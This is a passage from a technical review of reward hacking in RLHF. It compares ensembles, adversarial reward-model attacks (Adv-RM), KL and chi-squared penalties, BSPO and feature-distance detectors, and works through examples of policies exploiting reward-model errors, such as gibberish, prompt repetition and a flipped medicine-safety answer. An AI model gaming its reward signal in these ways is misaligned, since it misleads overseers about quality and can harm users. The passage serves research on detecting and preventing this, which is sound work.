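Making an ensemble more varied may reduce the errors its members share, but even models from different developers can fail together. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a policy whose reward was the average judgment of four language models from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Accuracy on grade-school math improved at first, then declined while the ensemble's reward kept rising. The experiment used a plain average, so it doesn't show whether penalizing disagreement would have helped.

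Disagreement may not increase on unfamiliar data. In the study by Sun and colleagues, the spread of the five models' scores was about the same on ordinary chat as on mathematics, legal questions, and Chinese and Japanese text. An advocate of ensembles can reply that the models may still score unfamiliar answers correctly, and this test did not measure whether they did.

### Searching for answers that divide the models

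Disagreement can also help developers find a reward model's mistakes and correct them. In Adv-RM, the method that Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) propose in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, a policy learns to write answers that one reward model scores highly and another scores very low. The policy maximizes

R₁ − λR₂

where R₁ is the score from the model under attack and R₂ the score from the second model. R₁ must also exceed the average score of the SFT model's answers to the same prompt. The team keeps only answers for which this gap is unusually large by the SFT model's standards. It pairs each with a good SFT answer, labels the SFT answer as preferred, adds about 1,000 such pairs to the training data and trains a new reward model. No person has to label anything. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeds.

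The search found serious errors in leading reward models. A 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, a 70-billion-parameter model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and a 340-billion-parameter model to text without punctuation. Human judges confirmed that these models had ranked the worse answer higher in 100%, 83% and 79% of the sampled pairs, respectively. Policies trained against a corrected reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as under ordinary training, but their best gold reward in the synthetic test was only slightly higher.

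Bukharin and colleagues also measured the correlation between the gap R₁ − λR₂ and gold reward. It was −0.05 among the SFT model's ordinary answers, so the gap contained almost no information about their quality, and −0.70 among the adversarial answers. They conclude that disagreement is useful for finding extreme failures but that subtracting it from every reward during training may mostly add noise.

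Even the second correlation is a generous test of disagreement, because the adversarial policy learned to make the two models disagree, while an ordinary policy may exploit errors they share. The team also tried λ values from 8 to 12 in its attacks, which make the gap mostly a measure of how low the second model scores an answer rather than a symmetric measure of spread. In an ablation, the success rate fell from 93% for the full method to 16% when the two models were weighted equally. With equal weights, the policy can find answers that both models score highly, but to different degrees. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses any bad answer that all the reward models overrate.

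### What cheaper ensembles give up

At the usual two bytes per parameter, the weights of five 7-billion-parameter reward models take up about 70 gigabytes of memory, compared with 14 for one model. Every answer also has to pass through all five. Eisenstein and colleagues got their best results by pretraining a separate network for each member of the ensemble, which takes far more compute. Adv-RM needs only one reward model in the final training run, but the whole process, including two rounds of attacks, took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224.

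LoRA ensembles keep one copy of the pretrained network and give each member its own adapter, often less than 1% of the network's size. In the version that *RewardUQ* describes, each member also has its own linear head. Sharing the network saves most of the memory, but each answer still needs a separate pass for every adapter. It also reduces diversity, since all members have the same pretraining and differ only in small updates. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that randomly initialized adapters were too similar to give satisfactory uncertainty estimates, so it added a term to the loss that pushes the members' matrices in different directions.

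Using several heads on one network takes even less compute, because each answer needs only one pass. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained three linear heads together with their shared network and used the lowest of the three scores as the reward in PPO. With 1.3-billion-parameter proxies, the policy reached a gold reward similar to that achieved with three separate reward models.

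The heads in this version no longer have independent features, which removes much of the distinction between disagreement and feature distance. If all the heads use the same features h, the variance of their scores is hᵀCh, where C is the covariance matrix of the heads' weights. AdvPO's uncertainty is the square root of the same expression with M⁻¹ in place of C. With three heads, the variance can respond to changes in at most two of the thousands of directions in feature space, whereas M covers them all. Ahmed and colleagues cite a study by Gleave and Irving in which disagreement among heads on a shared network was only weakly related to error. They suggest that their results differ because that study used summaries and theirs used more open-ended questions.

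Weight averaging merges the ensemble's members into one network by averaging their parameters, so the merged network takes no more compute to run than a single reward model. Hahami and colleagues note that it may be more robust than one model but no longer provides a distribution of scores, so there is no disagreement to measure.

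## The view that the policy's outputs should be limited instead

Feature distances and ensembles are both used to identify which scores are wrong. A simpler approach leaves the scores unchanged and limits how far the policy can move from the SFT model, on the theory that a reward model is reliable on the kind of answers it was trained on. The usual KL penalty does this. Its critics mostly accept the aim but argue that KL divergence is a poor measure of how far the policy has moved.

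### A charge on every token

Whenever the policy writes a token, the KL penalty compares two probabilities: the one the policy gave that token, and the one a frozen copy of the SFT model gives it in the same place. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, describe the usual implementation, in which each token earns the reward

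−β log(π(token) / π_SFT(token))

where π is the policy, π_SFT is the SFT model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The last token also earns the reward model's score. If the policy gave a token probability 0.6 and the SFT model gives it 0.2, the charge is β log 3, or about 1.1β. A token that the policy has made less likely earns a refund, so going from 0.6 to 0.2 pays back 1.1β. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the charges for a whole answer add up to β times the KL divergence, which is never negative.

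The penalty takes little compute, just one pass of the SFT model per answer. It also requires only a score from the reward model, so it works even when another company hosts the reward model and doesn't share its hidden states. If the annotators compared answers from the SFT model, a policy that stays near that model will mostly write answers like those in the preference data.

### Expensive rewordings and cheap mistakes

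KL divergence depends only on probabilities, which have no fixed relation to quality. Suppose someone asks when the library opens. The SFT model writes "The library opens at nine" 30% of the time and "Nine o'clock is when the doors open" once in a million. The two sentences are equally good, but a policy that writes the first 90% of the time has a KL divergence of about 0.8 on this prompt, while one that writes the second 90% of the time has a KL divergence of about 12. With β = 0.1, the KL penalty is 0.08 points of reward for the first policy and 1.2 for the second.

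Now suppose someone asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and they aren't. The SFT model begins with "No" 80% of the time and "Yes" 20% of the time, and the policy learns to reverse these figures. The KL divergence is again about 0.8, so the penalty is 0.08. If the reward model scores a confident "Yes" one point too high relative to "No", the reversal gains 0.6 points on average, far more than the penalty. The gold reward might fall by much more than 0.6 points.

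Gao and colleagues note more generally that some changes to a policy increase the KL divergence without affecting the proxy or gold reward, and that a very small, well-aimed change can alter its behavior substantially. IBL was developed partly because KL penalties also penalize harmless rewording.

### What the penalty did to gold reward

In 2022, Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size with several strengths of KL penalty. Gold reward followed the same curve against KL divergence across the runs. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle at an earlier point on the curve, much like stopping training early. The proxy reward at a given divergence was higher with the penalty, which widened the gap between proxy and gold, so they set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments. They warned that the result could be particularly sensitive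 to the training settings.

PPO's small steps and an explicit KL penalty both slow the drift away from the SFT model. In the same experiments, the small steps seemed to lead to less overoptimization than the penalty, and Gao and colleagues did not know why.

Later results are consistent with the comparison to early stopping, at least for a single reward model. Coste and colleagues found that the penalty needed to prevent overoptimization also lowered the final gold reward.

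KL divergence alone does not determine how much gold reward a policy can reach, and the direction in which the policy moves evidently matters too. Gao and colleagues found that PPO needs far more divergence than best-of-N for a similar improvement. Dai and colleagues later compared KL penalties of several strengths with a method that penalizes only tokens unlike those in the preference data. Under the KL penalties, gold reward rose consistently only while the policy was close to the SFT model, whereas under the other method it was still rising at larger divergences.

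### Rare answers with enormous errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the KL penalty can fail completely if the reward error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential. A policy can then reach any average proxy reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, while its answers are on average no better than the SFT model's.

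Suppose, for example, that the chance of an SFT answer having a reward error above t is 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. A policy that produces them 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the SFT model, gains at least 10 points of average proxy reward at a KL divergence of 0.15. A policy that produces errors above a million can get the same gain by doing so once in 100,000 answers, at a KL divergence of about 0.0003. If the chance of an error above t were e^(−t) instead, both policies would have a KL divergence of about 10.

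A penalty on Mahalanobis distance is harder to evade in this way. When the score is a linear function of the features, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that an answer scoring k standard deviations above the reference average must lie at a distance of at least k. The penalty on an extreme answer therefore grows at least in proportion to its score, however rarely the policy writes it. However, this penalty also applies to answers that deserve their extreme scores.

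Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model with the larger one. The scores were roughly normally distributed, except for the larger model's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. They then searched for high-scoring token sequences with an algorithm designed for attacking language models. The best sequence they found was very improbable, so a policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. The KL penalty would work very well against this attack. However, the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, and the theorem shows that the bad policies exist but not that PPO would find them. Bounding the reward also rules out those policies.

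The paper's other main result is that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then the best policy's gold reward grows without limit as developers weaken the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall, so if their reward models' errors were also light-tailed, those errors must have depended on quality. In Kwa and colleagues' example of such dependence, quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly, but on answers within one standard deviation of the average it makes normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. Although these errors average zero at every level of quality, the highest scores go almost entirely to middling answers with large positive errors, and stronger selection never raises average quality more than one standard deviation above the mean.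 A limit on KL divergence doesn't address this problem, because it doesn't indicate where the reward model is accurate.

### Chi-squared divergence in place of KL

One proposed repair keeps the limit on the policy but changes how to measure it. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, start from the ratio between an answer's probability under the policy and under the SFT model. Where KL divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio, chi-squared (χ²) divergence averages the ratio itself over the policy's answers, apart from constants. Call that average C. If ε² is the mean squared reward error on the SFT model's answers, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

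average reward error on the policy's answers ≤ √(C · ε²)

The paper states the bound for differences in reward between two answers. The bound gives the χ² penalty a justification that the KL penalty lacks, because it limits how much accuracy the reward model can lose when the policy changes.

Suppose the SFT model writes one answer once in 10,000 times, and the reward model overrates it by 10 points but makes no other mistakes. Then ε² is 0.01, so the reward model looks very accurate. A policy that writes this answer 10% of the time has an average error of 1 point. Its KL divergence from the SFT model is only 0.6, but C is about 101, and the bound is 1.004, very close to the true error.

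The two penalties also produce different policies from the same scores. If rewards range from 0 to R, the KL-penalized optimum can multiply an answer's probability by up to about exp(R/β), while the χ²-penalized optimum can multiply it by at most on the order of 1 + R/β. When R/β = 10, these limits are about 22,000 and 11.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a choice among four answers. The SFT model gives a decent answer half the time and an uninformative one almost all the rest of the time. An excellent answer and a terrible one each have probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons, so the preference data may well contain neither. The reward model could therefore confuse the two and still fit all its data. With n = 1,000 and β = 0.072, the KL-penalized policy gives the terrible answer 50% of the time. At the same β, the χ² version, which keeps a KL term for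 technical reasons, gives it about 0.4% of the time.

The team built this penalty into direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The change takes one line of code, and the result is called χPO. They trained 1-billion-parameter models to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4o compare the summaries with a baseline. The table shows how often each method won, in percent:

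| Setting | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.05, one pass through the data | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| β = 0.05, four passes | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| β = 0.005, one pass | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| β = 0.005, four passes | 51.6 | 0.5 |

Both methods got their best result in the first row, where the difference between them is within the margin of error. χPO is therefore much less sensitive to bad settings, but this experiment doesn't show that it beats well-tuned DPO. It also stayed considerably closer to the SFT model at the same β, so part of its advantage may come from a stronger penalty rather than a better one.

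Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-N with a well-chosen N can be optimal if the SFT model covers good answers thoroughly, but that too large an N leads to overoptimization. Their alternative accepts or rejects sampled answers at random, with probabilities chosen to imitate the χ²-penalized policy. Additional samples only improve the imitation, so performance doesn't decline as N grows. On grade-school math problems, as N grew, accuracy rose and then fell under best-of-N but rose and leveled off under the new method. They also prove that some dependence on C is unavoidable. For any selection method, there are cases where it falls short of a good policy by at least a quarter of √(C · ε²), with C now measured for that good policy.

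Yu and colleagues, who share an author with that paper, consider the method too conservative. They point out that it seldom beats best-of-N with a well-tuned N, and they blame the penalty for treating all unusual answers alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them. In the library example, C is about 810,000 for the policy that prefers the unusual sentence, but only 3.25 for the policy that reverses "Yes" and "No" about the medicines. Changing from KL to χ² therefore penalizes the harmless rewording far more heavily and barely affects the dangerous mistake. This does not contradict the theory, because its guarantees are weak when the reward model is already wrong about answers that the SFT model often gives.

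The theory behind χPO also assumes that the preference data come from the SFT model. Developers often reuse comparisons of other models' answers, and Rashidinejad and Tian show that the guarantee can then fail, because staying close to the SFT model doesn't help if that model is itself far from the preference data. Their example has three possible answers with rewards between 0 and 1. The best one appears often in the data, while a poor one appears in a single comparison, which it may win by luck. If the difference in reward is 1, the Bradley–Terry model gives the poor answer a 27% chance of winning. Depending on β, both DPO and χPO can then end up more than 0.15 below the best available policy, with a probability of at least 10%.

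### Limiting the policy to tokens that the data support

Dai and colleagues therefore measure familiarity against the preference data directly. Their method, behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO), uses a reward model that keeps the unembedding layer developers normally remove. They train the model on the usual preference loss and, with a weight of 0.01, on predicting each next token in the preference data. It can then score an answer and estimate how likely each of its tokens would be in that data. A token with an estimated probability below 0.0001 is "unsupported", and a single such token makes the whole answer unsupported.

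BSPO leaves the score unchanged and alters PPO's critic, a network that estimates how much reward is still to come after each token. It trains the critic to predict −15, lower than any real reward, after every unsupported token, and PPO then makes those tokens less probable. The method doesn't change the estimates for a policy that uses only supported tokens. Dai and colleagues prove that an idealized version improves steadily until it reaches the best policy of this kind. The proof concerns the proxy reward, so that policy gives good answers only if the reward model is accurate wherever the tokens are supported.

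To test that condition, they collected a policy's answers during ordinary PPO training and paired each with the initial model's answer to the same prompt. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of pairs with supported answers and 58.10% of pairs with unsupported ones. Two repetitions with other random seeds gave 71.56% against 62.25%, and 74.81% against 59.01%. The gap appeared in all three runs, but the main text reports only the largest.

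It is less clear that unfamiliar tokens cause the errors. Unsupported answers come disproportionately from the later stages of training, when the policy has also had more time to exploit the proxy in other ways. Length is another possible explanation, because a longer answer has more chances to include a rare token. If one token in 1,000 were unsupported, about 10% of 100-token answers would be unsupported, compared with 39% of 500-token answers. Under plain PPO, the answers grew almost to the maximum length. Comparing supported and unsupported answers of similar length from the same stage of training would show whether unfamiliar tokens are the cause.

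The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter gold model, proxies with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter policy. With all three proxies, BSPO's gold reward kept rising during training and ended above that of plain PPO, PPO with a KL penalty, two pessimistic ensembles of four models, and a method that caps the proxy reward. Unsupported tokens became much more common as the other policies overoptimized, but stayed rare under BSPO. The method worked well with thresholds from 0.0001 down to 0.000001, and improved more slowly with thresholds ten times above or below that range.

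The team also ran a test with GPT-4o as the judge instead of a synthetic gold model. By the end of training, BSPO's answers beat the initial model's 61.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% for worst-case optimization and 46.8% for plain PPO. This test did not include a KL penalty.

### Density of text and density of features

BSPO also estimates density, but from text rather than hidden states, and the two kinds of estimate miss different things. A text estimate shows exactly where an answer becomes unusual, so training can discourage one token without affecting the rest, whereas feature distance gives a single number for the finished answer. BSPO's per-token threshold also penalizes rewording less than the KL penalty does. If a ten-token sentence has a probability of one in a million, spread evenly, each token has a probability of about 0.25, so BSPO could accept the unusual sentence about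 the library without penalty.

One surprising word is enough to make an answer unsupported, even if the word has no effect on the score. For example, a correct explanation of tides in verse could count as unsupported because of a single odd rhyme. Such a word doesn't affect feature distance if it leaves the reward model's hidden state unchanged, and this is harmless because the score can't change either.

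Text estimates have the opposite problem, in that they can miss faults that build up gradually. Language models often give repeated text a high probability, because each repetition makes the next one easier to predict. An answer that ends with sentence after sentence of good wishes might therefore contain no unsupported token, even though its features could be far from those of any normal answer. High likelihood is also an imperfect sign that text is familiar. Neither kind of estimate is likely to flag the confident "Yes" about the two medicines, because its wording is ordinary and its features probably are too.

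## The view that feature distance answers the wrong question

A detector that works in feature space can respond only to differences that the features contain. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that because of this limit, no refinement of the distance can make such detectors reliable. They study image classifiers, where the Mahalanobis detector originated. Reward models differ from classifiers in ways that weaken some steps of the argument and strengthen others.

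### The argument

The argument is that supervised training only requires a network to learn features that help with its task, so an unfamiliar input can have features similar to those of the training data. A network that learns to distinguish cats from dogs needs features for snouts and ears, but its training doesn't require one for wings. A photograph of an airplane may happen to contain some of the shapes or colors that distinguish cats from dogs, and its features then fall among those of the cats.

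Features also vary for reasons unrelated to novelty, so an ordinary cat in an odd pose might lie farther from the training data than the airplane. A better formula could ignore the irrelevant features, but which features are irrelevant depends on the unfamiliar data, which developers don't have in advance. Li and colleagues conclude that feature distance shows whether an input has unusual features, while the developer wants to know whether it comes from a different distribution.

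A developer using a reward model wants to know whether its score is wrong. The cat-and-dog classifier has no correct label for an airplane, but every answer has a gold reward, so the harm from a missing feature depends on whether people care about it. Omitting whether an explanation of the tides rhymes does no harm. If the features omit something people do care about, neither the score nor the distance reflects it. Suppose the annotators never checked whether citations were real. Preference training then did nothing to make the reward model distinguish real citations from invented ones, and an answer full of invented ones may get a high score at an ordinary distance.

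The step about training is weaker for reward models, because their features come largely from pretraining on general text. Preference training might preserve much of the information in those features, as AdvPO's derivation assumes.

### What an oracle could separate

To measure how much the features omit, Li and colleagues used four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They tested each network on images of textures, plants and animals, and on ImageNet-OOD, which contains objects outside those classes. For each network and dataset, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from labeled features from both familiar and foreign images. Real detectors have no foreign examples to learn from, so the oracle's errors on new images estimate the least error any feature-based detector could achieve, though a nonlinear oracle might do somewhat better.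 Even the oracle made substantial errors on the harder datasets.

A smaller experiment shows the problem more clearly. The team trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks until it was 95% accurate, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance detected them with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

The team also measured how much irrelevant features hurt detection. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, on familiar and foreign features together. They kept the 32, 64, 128 or 256 leading directions, whichever gave the Mahalanobis distance its best AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two transformer networks, it closed nearly all of the gap between the ordinary Mahalanobis detector and the oracle. But the best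 directions for one foreign dataset made detection worse on the others, so developers can't choose the directions without knowing what kind of foreign data they need to detect.

### Remedies that fell short

Li and colleagues tested several common repairs:

- Combining feature distance with the classifier's own confidence helped on some datasets but not consistently.
- Training the network to be uncertain on a set of foreign images improved detection of most new classes. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes in altered images, which the network should have handled.
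- Adding an "other" class worked only when the foreign test images resembled the training examples of that class. A network that had learned cups and skyscrapers as "other" recognized bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters and mice.
- Larger networks with more pretraining did better, but the gains were slow. With the largest, the oracle still had an error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD.
- A Bayesian last layer got worse at detection as the familiar training data increased, because its uncertainty about the weights shrank.

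The Bayesian result doesn't directly apply to reward models. AdvPO's uncertainty also shrinks as preference data accumulate, but it is meant to estimate the error in the head's weights. If the labels are sound and the reward is linear in the features, more data reduce that error, so lower uncertainty is correct even for an answer from an unfamiliar source.

Some earlier evidence also suggests that supervised training can improve features for detection. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) compared pretrained networks before and after fine-tuning on the familiar classes. Fine-tuning raised the Mahalanobis AUROC from 67.2% to 94.4% for a vision transformer separating two similar image collections, and from 75.5% to 97.9% for a BERT language model recognizing requests outside a chatbot's range. These networks had broad pretraining,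 as reward models do, whereas the cat, airplane and truck network was trained on only three classes. Li and colleagues themselves found that detection improved sharply when the pretraining data included images similar to the foreign ones.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) supports their account of the remaining gap. In 19 tests on images, text and documents, a linear classifier trained with labeled foreign examples reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00. Detectors without such examples nearly always did worse. The difference was at most 0.10 in most tests but reached 0.29 in the hardest.

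### Feature collapse

In feature collapse, a network maps clearly different inputs to nearly the same features. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, propose to prevent it by making the network roughly preserve distances. For any two inputs x and x′, they want

L₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x′‖

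where L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The lower bound rules out collapse, and the upper bound keeps trivial changes to the input from moving the features far.

Their method, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), limits how much each layer's weights can stretch a vector. Many networks add the result of each layer's computation to the layer's input. If the results for two inputs differ by at most half the distance between those inputs, the sums stay at least half that distance apart. SNGP also replaces the output layer with a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training features. It was competitive with an ensemble of separate networks at detecting unfamiliar inputs in image classification and chatbot requests.

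The worst-case guarantee weakens quickly with depth. If each of 32 layers preserves at least half of a distance, the whole network is guaranteed to preserve only about two ten-billionths of it, though it may preserve far more in practice.

A reward model also needs a meaningful distance between texts. Liu and colleagues suggest similarity of meaning, but an answer that gets a drug dose wrong by a factor of ten is very similar in meaning to the correct one. The upper bound would keep the two answers' features close, even though their gold rewards differ greatly. Preserving distances also preserves harmless variation, which InfoRM tries to remove.

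Last-layer uncertainty estimates like those used by AdvPO and Bayesian heads can fail because of collapse. In *How to Train a Shallow Ensemble*, Schäfer, Kellner and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict the energy of a group of atoms from their positions. They applied the Laplace approximation to a trained network's last layer and scored the uncertainty estimate on a scale where 100% is perfect and 0% is no better than assuming the same uncertainty everywhere.

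On an ionic liquid (a liquid salt), the estimate scored −77.5%. Some very low-density arrangements of the atoms had errors above 50 millielectronvolts per atom, yet their estimated uncertainty was as low as that of ordinary arrangements. The team then turned the last layer into a small ensemble and retrained it with a loss that rewards accurate uncertainty, but the score fell to −137.6%. Retraining the whole network with the same loss raised the score to 65.6%. They conclude that the original network had given the low-density arrangements effectively the same features as ordinary ones, so no last layer could separate them.

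The team had reshuffled the dataset to remove a difference between the validation and test sets, so this was not a test on wholly new data. Collapse also didn't happen on every material. The original last-layer estimate had positive scores on two of the other four, and retraining the last layer was enough to give a positive score on a third.

If a reward model maps bad answers to the same features as good ones, AdvPO's uncertainty estimate and the Mahalanobis distance will both be low for the bad answers. The retraining method that worked for atoms is hard to apply here because its loss compares each estimated uncertainty with an actual error. Schäfer and colleagues could calculate that error because they had a reference energy for every arrangement of atoms. Preference pairs contain no gold scores, so developers would have to collect them for the kinds of answers that the reward model misjudges.

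### Foreign data with a higher density

Even when the features differ, low density may be the wrong thing to look for. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a network to estimate the probability density of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then applied it to photographs of house numbers. The network assigned higher density to the house numbers, which averaged 2.39 bits per pixel value, than to new images of animals and vehicles, which averaged 3.46 (fewer bits mean higher density). Each image has 3,072 values, so the density of a typical house number was about 2^3,300 times that of a typical animal or vehicle image. Two other types of density model gave the same ordering, and averaging five networks didn't reverse it.

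The team's explanation is that the house numbers "sit inside" the other collection, with roughly the same average pixel values but less variation. A Gaussian's density is highest at its center, so data clustered more tightly around that center will look more familiar than the reference data. Feature distance has the same problem. Suppose a group of unfamiliar answers has the same mean as the reference answers but 20% less variance in every direction. With 4,096 Gaussian features, their average squared distance is about 3,277, compared with 4,096 for ordinary answers. That is nine standard deviations lower, so the unfamiliar answers would look safer than ordinary ones. An optimized policy that writes nearly the same bland answer to every prompt could produce features like these, and a penalty on distance would reward it.

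A two-sided test, which flags unusually small distances as well as large ones, would catch this case. MOP flags only large distances, and the IBL penalty always decreases as answers approach the mean.

The house-number result concerns densities of raw pixels, and the team suspects that their models captured low-level statistics instead of the content of the images. Features from a trained classifier can avoid this problem. In Balachandran's tests, the Mahalanobis distance in feature space separated the same two collections with an AUROC of 0.999. The variance calculation still holds in any space, but only experiments can show whether hacked answers ever cluster this way.

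### Densities that depend on the coordinates

Better density estimation would not remove the difficulty. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, assume that the detector has the exact density and show that its verdicts still depend on how the developer chooses to represent the data. If an invertible function f changes the coordinates, the new density at f(h) is

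p(h) / |det J(h)|

where J(h) is the matrix of f's derivatives at h. Where f stretches space, the density falls, and where f compresses space, it rises. The underlying answers are the same.

Suppose the natural logarithm of answer length in the reference data follows a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and the median length is 200 tokens. A 400-token answer then has about twice the density of a 50-token answer on the logarithmic scale, but only about a quarter of its density when length is measured in plain tokens. A detector that flags low density would therefore flag the short answer first on the logarithmic scale and the long answer first in plain tokens.

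Le Lan and Dinh prove that invertible changes of coordinates can produce almost any ranking of the data by density. They also show that such a change can swap the densities of an ordinary point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution exactly as it was. This matters for InfoRM because its training pulls the compressed features toward a standard normal distribution. Even if the features had exactly that distribution, the answers far from the center would not necessarily be the anomalous ones. According to Le Lan and Dinh, the problem remains even if the representation contains only relevant information.

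An invertible linear transformation of the features does not change the Mahalanobis distance. But the layers of a network are nonlinear, so the distance can rank answers differently at different depths. AdvPO can justify using the last layer because the score is linear in that layer's features, so an error in the head's weights affects the score in proportion to those features. The choice of features is then no longer arbitrary, but this justifies the distance only as a measure of errors in the head.

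A ratio of two densities does not depend on coordinates, because the factor |det J(h)| cancels. Li and colleagues also regard a ratio as the right target, since by Bayes' rule the odds that an input is foreign are proportional to its density under the foreign data divided by its density under the familiar data. If familiar data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and foreign data follow one with mean 2, both with variance 1, flagging low density under the true familiar distribution gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Flagging a high ratio is the same as flagging large values, and it gives 0.92 because familiar values far below zero no longer cause false alarms.

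*Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik) defends such ratios as a principled method, not merely a patch. But someone has to specify the foreign distribution. In reward optimization, the output distribution of the policy being optimized is a natural candidate, because that policy produces the suspicious answers. The KL penalty already uses such a ratio, between the policy and the SFT model, so it avoids the problem of coordinates, though it has other problems.

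### Irrelevant variation

Relative Mahalanobis distance, which Ren and colleagues proposed in 2021, applies the idea of a ratio to features. Their starting point is that the squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum with one term for each independent direction:

D² = l₁²/λ₁ + l₂²/λ₂ + …

where l is how far the input lies from the mean along a direction and λ is the variance of the reference data there. When they tried to separate two similar image collections, foreign images had larger terms only in the 120 directions with the most variance. In the remaining directions, the terms were similar for familiar and foreign images, but together they made up a large part of the total and obscured the difference.

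Ren and colleagues therefore use a relative distance. They compute the squared distance to each class, then subtract the squared distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data regardless of class. Directions in which the classes don't differ contribute about equally to both distances and nearly cancel. In the image test, this raised the AUROC from 75.0% to 81.1%. But after fine-tuning, the plain and relative distances performed similarly in most of their tests. Li and colleagues later found that on transformers the relative distance performed only slightly better than the plain one, or worse, and well below the distance computed on the best directions.

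The formula also fails for a reward model with a single reference Gaussian, because with only one class, the class distance and the background distance are identical and their difference is zero for every answer. Developers could instead fit the background Gaussian to a broad sample of text, but they would have to decide which text to include.

A better reward model may not give a better detector. In a network that classifies genetic sequences, Ren and colleagues found that test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7% between training steps 50,000 and 500,000, while the AUROC of the plain Mahalanobis distance fell from 66.2% to 53.1%. The relative Mahalanobis distance improved along with accuracy.

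The length of the feature vector is another source of irrelevant variation. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared image classifiers at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images. One with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet wrongly accepted 58.2% of unfamiliar images, while another with 84.5% accuracy wrongly accepted 31.3%. In the first network, the lengths of the feature vectors varied much more than a Gaussian allows, and images with short vectors got low distances whether they were familiar or not. The detector often missed plain black images for this reason.

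Their fix is to divide each feature vector by its length before fitting the Gaussian, so only its direction counts. This improved detection consistently across 44 ImageNet models. *MahaVar* (2026) builds on the normalized distance and reports that detection can improve further by using an input's distances to all the classes, not only the nearest.

AdvPO's square-root term is proportional to the length of the feature vector. Normalizing the vector removes that dependence, but the score of a linear head also depends on length. A policy could therefore raise its reward by making the vector longer in a familiar direction without changing the normalized distance. Many language models, including the Llama family, already rescale the final hidden state to a nearly standard length, so normalization may have a smaller benefit and a smaller drawback for them.

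The evidence conflicts on whether dividing by the variance helps or hurts. Li and colleagues fitted Gaussians to a network's features and gradually replaced the covariance matrix with the identity, which turns Mahalanobis distance into Euclidean distance. As they did this, the Gaussians fitted the familiar data worse, but detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. Balachandran got a similar result, which he explains by noting that the unfamiliar data differed from the familiar data mostly along high-variance directions, while Mahalanobis distance gave too much weight to low-variance directions, where the two barely differed.

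Miao and colleagues found the opposite in InfoRM's space, where Mahalanobis distance separated hacked answers from normal ones and Euclidean distance did not. The two findings are compatible if hacked answers deviate along low-variance directions and new classes of images along high-variance ones. That would fit the claim that the right distance depends on what the developer wants to detect. Training a policy under a Mahalanobis penalty also favors exploiting errors along the high-variance directions, where moving a given distance adds the least penalty.

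### Dilution in high dimensions

Even directions that contain nothing misleading add noise, which is one reason that InfoRM's smaller feature space should help. Take the earlier example of an exploit that shifts an answer by 5 standard deviations along one direction, and a detector that flags squared distances above the level that only 1% of reference answers reach. If the features are Gaussian, the probability of detecting the shifted answer depends on the number of dimensions:

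| Dimensions | 1% threshold for squared distance | Share of shifted answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.21 | 98% |
| 100 | 135.8 | 26% |
| 128 | 168.1 | 21% |
| 4,096 | about 4,310 | 2% |

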